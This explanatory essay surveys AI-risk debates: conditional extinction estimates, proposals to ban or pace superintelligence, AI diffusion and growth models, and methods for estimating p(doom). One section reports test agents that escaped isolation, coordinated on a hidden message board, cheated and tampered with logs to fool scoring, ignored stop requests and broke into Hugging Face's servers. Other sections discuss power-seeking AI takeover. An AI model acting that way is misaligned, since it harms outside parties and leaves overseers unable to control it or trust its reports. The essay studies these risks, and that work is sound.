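That is a good answer to people who feel reassured because they can't picture how a takeover would happen. It works less well against people who doubt that training will go wrong, because the takeover argument requires the AI to have goals its makers did not intend. Someone who thinks developers have a 70% chance of getting the goals right should put the probability of this kind of takeover at no more than 30%, whatever weapons a hostile AI could invent.

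### Why a single p(doom) fits the argument badly

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and so is MIRI's central claim. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current methods and understanding. Its research leaders give a probability of "upward of 90%", but only if governments take no aggressive action soon. A p(doom) stated without these conditions mixes a judgement about technology with a forecast about politics.

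A researcher might think there is a 95% chance of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 60% chance that governments will stop anyone from building it. Her p(doom) by this route would be 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. If governments then signed a strong treaty and she raised the chance of prevention to 90%, her p(doom) would fall to 9.5%. She would seem to have become an optimist, although she still thought the technology was just as deadly.

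Amodei is much more hopeful than MIRI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the picture of AI developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and govern AI, and that good choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. MIRI agrees that people's choices matter, but thinks the most important is whether to build superintelligence at all.

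### Ban it, slow it or attach conditions

People who fear a catastrophe disagree about what to do, partly because they disagree about how long it would take to solve the training problem. MIRI thinks it could take several generations of researchers, so it wants a ban. Someone who thinks a few more months between models would help substantially might prefer a coordinated slowdown. Someone who trusts tests to show when a system is safe enough could support letting companies keep building under certain conditions.

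The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. MIRI also wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking advanced chips and confining the most powerful AI work to a few monitored sites, so that they could shut it down quickly.

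In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses humans across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The largest models passed that amount of computing in 2023. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

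Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the ban and the pause are separate demands. The pause would end once the rules were in place, while Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban. The ban would also be harder to apply. Officials can estimate how much computing power a company plans to use, but they may not know whether a model could disempower humanity until the company has trained it, which could be too late if MIRI is right.

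Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, when Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. Sanders renewed his demand on the Senate floor on 2 December (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). The bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills would also face opposition from Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

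Supporters of a coordinated slowdown want AI development to continue, but more slowly. AI company employees made the case in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Amodei had grown more worried because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the prospect that AI will soon improve itself without human help. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating across the industry and eventually between countries. China rejected the call, as Shapira noted in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

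On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. After training each new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his comparison, Amodei offered to slow to 50. After the November announcement, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revised the 50 to 85. Häggström's own advice is "You need to stop the car!" He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and superintelligence. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up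 to 12 weeks, and 90-day waits to almost 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, because companies could keep using their older models for research while they waited.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before moving past each new level of capability. They want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A company with adequate safeguards could continue without a fixed delay, so this policy depends on who decides what is adequate and whether their tests can detect a system that hides its abilities.

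People can support such conditions without expecting extinction. Pinker thinks doom scenarios are a distraction, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight and human control. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

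## Whether AI spreads evenly, and whether either position needs it to

Accelerationists and people who fear AI both tend to infer what will happen to everyone from what a system can do in a laboratory. But hospitals, farms and ministries may take years to make much use of a new model. Critics therefore accuse both camps of assuming uniform diffusion, meaning that AI reaches all sectors, firms and countries at about the same speed and with about the same effect.

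Critics rarely put the charge to both camps in exactly those terms. The Breakthrough Journal essay comes close when it contrasts how technologies really spread with "the frictionless environments of spreadsheets, political imaginaries, and science fiction". *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher's column in The Korea Times, criticizes both "fantasists" and "doomsters", but accuses only the fantasists of forgetting how much of the economy AI will barely touch. It takes engineered pandemics and escaped AI agents seriously.

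The best-known critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say that utopian and dystopian visions of AI share "a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species". Their argument that AI will spread slowly is separate from this objection to picturing AI as an independent being, and someone could accept the slow-spread argument while still expecting AI to become an independent agent. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades but attach no probabilities to this forecast. They reject probabilities of catastrophe as a guide to policy in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

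### Four stages between the laboratory and the economy

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described how new things spread. A few enthusiasts try them first, many people follow after seeing them work for others, and the most reluctant come last, so the share of users traces an S-shaped curve over time. Narayanan and Kapoor adapt this theory and divide the path of AI into four stages. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, uses legal software as an example, which we can extend to all four:

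- **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method or model, such as the next version of a large language model.
- **Innovation.** A company turns the model into a product, such as a tool for legal research.
- **Adoption.** People and firms decide to use the product. A law firm buys the tool and its lawyers learn how to work with it.
- **Diffusion.** Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the product. The law firm might stop charging by the hour, and courts might decide how lawyers must check what the tool produces.

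Each stage can take a long time. Good products lag behind good models because a model can do well on a test and still be unreliable at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, and is a poor measure of how they would handle a client. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

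Invention can also be slow when researchers need experience from the real world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself and surpassed every human after three hours of training. Losing at chess harms no one, so AlphaZero could play millions of games. Developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades, because they have to learn on roads where a mistake can kill someone. Much of what an AI would need to know about a particular job is also either a trade secret or something experienced staff have never written down.

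The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" forecast, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. Self-driving cars took that long because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and that could change. This is a good reply about driving, but it works less well for a drug whose side effects take five years to appear, since an AI that learned from very few examples would still have to wait for the side effects.

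Adoption depends on people changing their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, though any paying user could have done so with a click.

The last stage is often the slowest because it requires many people to change together. In slides for a World Bank conference, Arvind Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners of steam-powered factories had arranged their machines around shafts that ran from one big engine. Replacing that engine with an electric motor gained them little, and the large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

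Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI will be gradual even if its abilities grow very fast, because most of the obstacles lie outside the technology. For example, a smarter model cannot change the law that requires a doctor to sign a prescription. Their argument doesn't assume that AI will stop improving, so they were puzzled in 2025 when disappointment with GPT-5 led readers to agree with them.

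### What gains in a few sectors do for the whole economy

Suppose AI doubles the output of some sectors and does nothing for the rest. Economists often use the following formula to work out how much total output would rise:

Y = (sum of a_i × X_i^r)^(1/r)

Y is total output and X_i is the output of sector i. Both are multiples of their starting levels, so an X_i of 2 means the sector's output has doubled. The weight a_i is the sector's share of the economy at the start, and the weights add up to 1. r describes how easily people can replace one sector's products with another's. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, where r = 1 − 1/σ. At an elasticity of 0.5, if legal advice became 10% cheaper relative to childcare, people would use only about 5% more of it relative to childcare.

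The Oxford columnist estimates that manufacturing, law and banking together make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity there, the columnist says, total output would rise by only 20%. In the formula, that is the case where r = 1:

Y = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

Even that is generous, because it assumes the sectors substitute for each other perfectly. A parent with twice as much legal advice and no more childcare is not 20% better off. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula gives:

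Y = 1 / (0.8/1 + 0.2/2) = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11

Total output now rises by 11%. If AI made those three sectors infinitely productive, the term 0.2/X would be zero and Y would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. Unlimited gains in a fifth of the economy would add at most 25% to total output, because people would still need homes, meals and care, and the sectors that supply them would be no more productive.

| Share of the economy that gains | Size of the gain | Total output, perfect substitution | Total output, elasticity of 0.5 |
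|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | doubles | 1.20 times | 1.11 times |
| 20% | unlimited | unlimited | 1.25 times |
| 50% | doubles | 1.50 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | unlimited | unlimited | 2 times |
| 95% | unlimited | unlimited | 20 times |

These figures assume that nobody changes jobs and no sector gets extra machines. In reality, people would move. Suppose AI did all the work of the columnist's three sectors, and their workers, whom we assume are also a fifth of the total, took equally productive jobs elsewhere. Output in the other sectors would rise by a quarter, and the ceiling would be 1.25/0.8, or about 1.56, instead of 1.25. But retraining bankers as builders would take years.

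The most important number in the table is the share of the economy that AI reaches. The ceiling rises from 1.25 to 20 as that share rises from 20% to 95%. The columnist's 20% may well be too low, since the columnist also estimates that up to half of all jobs in Britain and America are vulnerable to automation. Jobs can be vulnerable without their sector doubling its output, but the two estimates still fit poorly together.

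### The dispute over growth and jobs

Amodei has predicted that AI will raise American growth from about 2% a year to between 10% and 15%, according to the same column. After ten years at 10%, the economy would be a little more than twice as large as it would have been at 2%. If the elasticity is 0.5 and inputs are fixed, AI would have to reach at least 53% of the economy to produce that difference, even if it made every sector it reached infinitely productive. The criticism about diffusion therefore seriously weakens forecasts of this kind, because they require AI to reach most of the economy within the decade, though not every sector at once.

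Speed matters as much as reach. A twentyfold increase in output amounts to about 3% growth a year if it takes a century, and about 16% a year if it takes twenty years.

People who build AI and people who study labour markets disagree just as sharply about jobs. Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs expects a rise of about half a percentage point as workers adjust. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* attributes the gap to disagreements about how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only about 5% of jobs in the next decade. Economists who share his doubts point out that people have often wrongly predicted that new machines would cause mass unemployment.

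Other economists think those precedents may mislead. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, notes that AI keeps improving across a wide range of mental tasks, whereas the steam engine did only certain things. When machines took over farm work, farm workers could move to factories and offices. Anton Korinek argues that a machine that could learn any new job more cheaply than a person would leave people with "nothing to switch to". In the formula's terms, Acemoglu expects the untouched share of the economy to stay large, while Korinek asks what happens if it keeps shrinking. The history of slow diffusion supports Acemoglu about the next few years but is much weaker evidence about where the process ends.

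### How far AI has spread

Many statistics about adoption count people who have access to AI or have tried it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Those figures are now more than two years old and use has grown since, but hours of use are still a better measure of adoption than the number of users.

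Some professions have taken up AI quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used it daily or several times a week. Neither figure shows what people used it for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most tasks are mundane, even in high-risk professions. Using a chatbot to tidy up an email, for example, doesn't change how a law firm works.

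Heavy use doesn't necessarily bring large gains either. The AI Futures Project also cites a survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, in which 62% of respondents said they already used AI to help them code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says AI writes 30% of the company's code. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor, in a 2025 essay quoted by Second Thoughts, judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to want it.

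In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technology had already made those parts quick. Regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They think competition can also cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the lawyers produce more, but neither client is better off.

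Researchers can also reach very different figures for AI use in the same profession. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who once used ChatGPT to look up a drug interaction might count in the larger figure but not the smaller one. Neither figure shows how many treatments AI has changed.

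AI's effects also differ by country. In its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank calls AI "a rare path to greater prosperity" for developing countries, some of which skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. The Oxford columnist replies that AI threatens the routine work that poor countries have used to grow richer. Call centres alone employ more than 17 million people worldwide, and Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with its population. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI has helped firms in countries such as the Philippines cut their prices and compete harder with American ones. We cannot tell which effect is larger from how many people in a country use chatbots.

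### What slow adoption does to the case for speed

Andreessen's argument that delay causes deaths depends on AI reaching patients. Suppose a new model could design a better cancer drug in 2027, but trials and approval took eight years. If hospitals and drug companies were ready to use the model as soon as it was built, a one-year delay in building it would still make each patient wait an extra year. But if they were still years behind in using the models they already had, they wouldn't use the new one right away, and delaying it would cause fewer deaths. Anyone who accepts Andreessen's reasoning should therefore want faster trials and better hospital software at least as much as faster progress at OpenAI.

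Slow diffusion also complicates the argument that a rival state will build AI anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain economic power from a new technology by spreading it through their economies. If he is right, the United States could delay training its next models by six months and still pull ahead of China by using existing ones better.

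Military power may be different, because an army can gain a great deal from a single system even if no farm or school ever uses it. The history of factory electrification is therefore unlikely to reassure a general who fears falling behind. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on the domestic economy leads them to overlook competition between states and spying on AI companies. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

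### Alarm requires only a few adopters

The charge of assuming that AI spreads evenly does not fit "AI 2027" well. The AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In it, AI transforms AI research first, and the rest of the economy lags behind. By March 2027, the best model can program better than any human and works at 30 times human speed. The companies that own such models use them to build superintelligence. America and China set up special economic zones with fewer rules to get round the obstacles to wider adoption. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, defended it against Kapoor in a public debate in May 2025 and conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, though less likely.

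Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, has since named this lag the "diffusion gap." In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines it as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. His use of the concept implies that he doesn't expect a capable model to affect the whole world at once.

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says the two focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones without asking anyone. In July 2025, Elon Musk's social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it was restored. Their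 continued use is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of errors will keep AI out of use for decades.

The AI Futures Project says the adopters that matter most in its scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. It admits that industry faces more barriers, especially where AI would need robots and refitted factories. AI companies face very few because their staff know how to use the technology, nobody regulates their internal research closely, and they can use a new model long before they sell it.

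Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improving AI would still run into obstacles that better technical design cannot remove. But they add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The evidence on self-improvement has grown. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

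Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. METR also measured progress by scores on well-defined tests. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that such tests exaggerate how useful a model is in practice, so a company could double its rate of progress on them without moving twice as fast towards a system that can run a business. Even so, the report supports the AI Futures Project on the narrower question of who adopts first, because AI seems to have changed AI research well before changing most other work.

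MIRI's account of a rapid takeover does not depend on AI spreading evenly. An AI that can help design its successor and plan in secret could become dangerous even if most people had never used it. A slow takeover, by contrast, depends on people gradually handing over control. If companies adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and keep people in charge of it, that danger would take decades to develop and might never arise.

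### Harm from a model that nobody had adopted

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates that claim, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI was using only for its own research and did not intend to release.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been bypassing those restrictions since May, when one left a note asking others for a missing file. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the system, which also wiped the agents' messages, and testing resumed.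 By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

Many of the agents were working on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents looked for ways to cheat, and some searched other companies' computers. Starting on 10 July, they gained access to Hugging Face's systems, ran their own programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and traced the attack to its agents the next day.

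The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the right answers by cheating. They believed the scoring system would also check how they had found those answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents did, and report on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents tried to tamper with logs to help fool the scoring system. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* that one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and that agents often delegated parts of their assignments to others. But their coordination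 was imperfect, and OpenAI found them getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to stop.

Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the answer. Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The writers at Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, and they have a point about the alarming language people used afterwards. But Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the intrusion either way. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had, in effect, deployed the model by letting it run thousands of computer tasks, and that ordinary measures such as better isolation and monitoring, both of which OpenAI is now strengthening, would have prevented the harm. That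 reply keeps their thesis true by stretching "deploy" to cover tests inside a laboratory. The thesis is then less reassuring than it seemed, because slow adoption by customers cannot protect anyone from a model that hasn't been released.

The damage was small. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data, and it could still shut the agents down. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair because the incident showed that harm can come before adoption, but not that the harm would be catastrophic.

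### Attackers, defenders and time

Uneven diffusion can increase the danger when attackers adopt AI before defenders do. A criminal who gets a system that finds software flaws can use it that day, while a hospital has to find the money, choose a supplier and check that an update won't stop its scanners from working. If the criminal takes a week and the hospital takes six months, he has almost half a year to attack, even if both end up with equally good tools.

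Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples make this problem look worse. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. The rules and habits that keep unreliable AI away from patients and passengers can also keep out AI that would protect them. Criminals do not follow those rules, and OpenAI expects that many other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

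The same problem weakens one of the arguments for acceleration. Prakash Narayanan expects many AI systems to keep one another in check, but they can do so only if several are about equally capable. If one company uses AI to speed up its research and gains a long lead, its rivals' systems may be unable to stop what it builds. Andreessen's promise that "everyone gets the thing" would help only if everyone got it at roughly the same time. On this point accelerationists depend more than their opponents on AI spreading almost evenly, at least among the leading companies.

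With d/acc, Buterin aims to use the unevenness to people's advantage by spreading defensive technologies first. A government could, for example, pay hospitals to fix their software before companies release models that are much better at breaking into it. Narayanan and Kapoor make similar proposals for resilience, though they do not expect superintelligence.

Slow adoption can also make AI safer by giving people time to respond. If a few hospitals try a sepsis tool and it fails, the others can avoid it. If AI takes thirty years to change office work instead of three, young people can choose different careers, and governments can change how they tax and support people. The extra time helps with harms that show up early, on a small scale, and among people who will report them. It would not help with a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop, which is the case MIRI worries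 about most.

People also have to notice the early failures and act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. When the outage came in early July, the leaders handling it did not know the board existed.

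## How a catastrophe probability is produced

OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which gives people a reason to raise their p(doom) but doesn't show by how much. A person can produce a number by estimating the probability of each step towards catastrophe and multiplying the results, by starting from the ways humanity might survive, or by combining other people's estimates. Each method involves choices that can make the answer several times higher or lower.

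### Multiplying the steps to disaster

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they can model what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems.

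| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
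| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Premises 3 and 5 lower the final probability most. On premise 3, developers need only an APS system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and Carlsmith thought ordinary testing would expose many of the situations in which it behaves badly. He expected a perfectly safe system to be much harder to build. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is much less severe than everyone losing control of the future.

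He gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected people to see smaller failures first and respond to them. Someone who thinks OpenAI's handling of its agents was typical should be less confident that people will respond. Raising the probability of premise 4 from 65% to 90%, with nothing else changed, would make the overall probability of catastrophe about 7%.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit his premises. He left out disasters in which AI helps a human tyrant or a terrorist, so his 5% is not a complete p(doom).

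In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10%, without publishing new credences for the six premises. Even if he had become certain of premise 1, the product would have risen only to about 8%, so faster progress in AI can't easily explain the whole change. He had probably also become more worried about at least one later step.

When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He offered the numbers mainly so that people could say where they disagreed with him.

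### Why more premises tend to mean less doom

In principle, splitting a claim into more premises shouldn't change its probability. If a claim has a 40% chance of being true, it might split into one step with a 50% chance and a second with an 80% chance if the first happens, and the product is still 40%.

In practice, the total tends to fall as the number of premises grows, partly because people hesitate to call any speculative claim almost certain. Someone who gives every premise 90% will get 73% from three premises, 53% from six and 28% from twelve, without having learned anything new about AI.

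People also forget that each premise should be judged as if the earlier ones were true. For premise 4, that means supposing that companies badly want APS systems and that the dangerous ones are much easier to build. A reader who overlooks this might find premise 4 far-fetched and give it 30% instead of Carlsmith's 65%, which would lower the final answer from 5.1% to 2.4%. Yudkowsky calls errors of this kind the "multiple-stage fallacy".

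Carlsmith checked his result by reducing the argument to three premises: people can build APS systems, dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiplied to about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Using fewer premises is also risky because a person who considers "AI takes over the world" as a single claim may overlook how many things have to happen first.

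Another reason to treat the product as a minimum is that this same kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity when there was little profit in doing so. Premise 2 would then be false, but the system could still take over.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. They start from the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and look for ways in which that could fail to happen. They find four:

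- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop anyone from building AI that powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy us.

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives if any of them lands heads, and dies only if all four land tails. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each story comes true when the ones before it have failed, then:

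P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

They work out the result for several imaginary people:

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
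| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely as the pessimist does. Over four stories, that difference compounds, so their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives every story a probability between 5% and 25%. They put her p(doom) at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, because 24% is the result for five stories instead of four.

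They argue that p(doom) should be at least 5% for anyone who takes the obstacles seriously. Suppose someone is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI, leaving a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep her p(doom) below 5%, she must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work, since 0.20 × 0.25 is 0.05.

Many people are that confident, so the argument depends on the objections to each story. A worldwide ban would need every country to give up something valuable and trust its rivals to do the same. Alignment has to overcome competition between humans and AI for resources. Oversight has to keep working for the next few thousand years, the period Cappelen and colleagues consider. If oversight carried a 0.1% risk of disaster each year, the risk would be about 7% over 75 years but 63% over a thousand. A reader concerned only with this century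 can therefore accept their point about oversight and still arrive at a much lower probability.

Their definition of doom is also unusual. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI governs but people still run their own lives, which Carlsmith would probably count as disempowerment.

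Cappelen and colleagues say their approach makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive, instead of letting them only criticise stories about its destruction. This changes the probability because people are cautious about speculative claims, whether they predict doom or survival. Someone who never gives such a claim more than a 50% chance would have a p(doom) of at most 1.6% using Carlsmith's six premises, but at least 6.25% using the four survival stories.

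Neither starting point is neutral. Someone who thinks powerful AI would be harmless unless people made serious mistakes will find it strange to treat survival as the thing that needs explaining, though she can still use the formula by giving alignment a 95% chance of success. The result also depends on how many survival stories are included. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that readers could add a category for other ways to survive. If someone gave that category a 50% chance of working when everything else had failed, every p(doom) in the table would halve.

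### Asking thousands of researchers

Few people build a model like these before they give a probability. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round, in which 2,778 researchers answered questions almost identical to those in earlier rounds. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), all of them had published in leading AI journals or conferences.

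AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

The share of respondents who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on how the question was worded, according to the finding quoted by IFLScience. When AI Impacts added a time limit of 100 years, the median stayed at 5%. Researchers may think almost all of the danger falls within the next century, or few of them may have thought much about the date.

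Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question. It also relayed the complaint, which DAIR shares, that talk of apocalyptic risks distracts people from existing harms. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underrate the survey's methods because of various misunderstandings, some of them due to a terse early write-up. The complaint about distraction could be right even if AI Impacts measured opinion perfectly, because it concerns what people should discuss.

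AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (10%) replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

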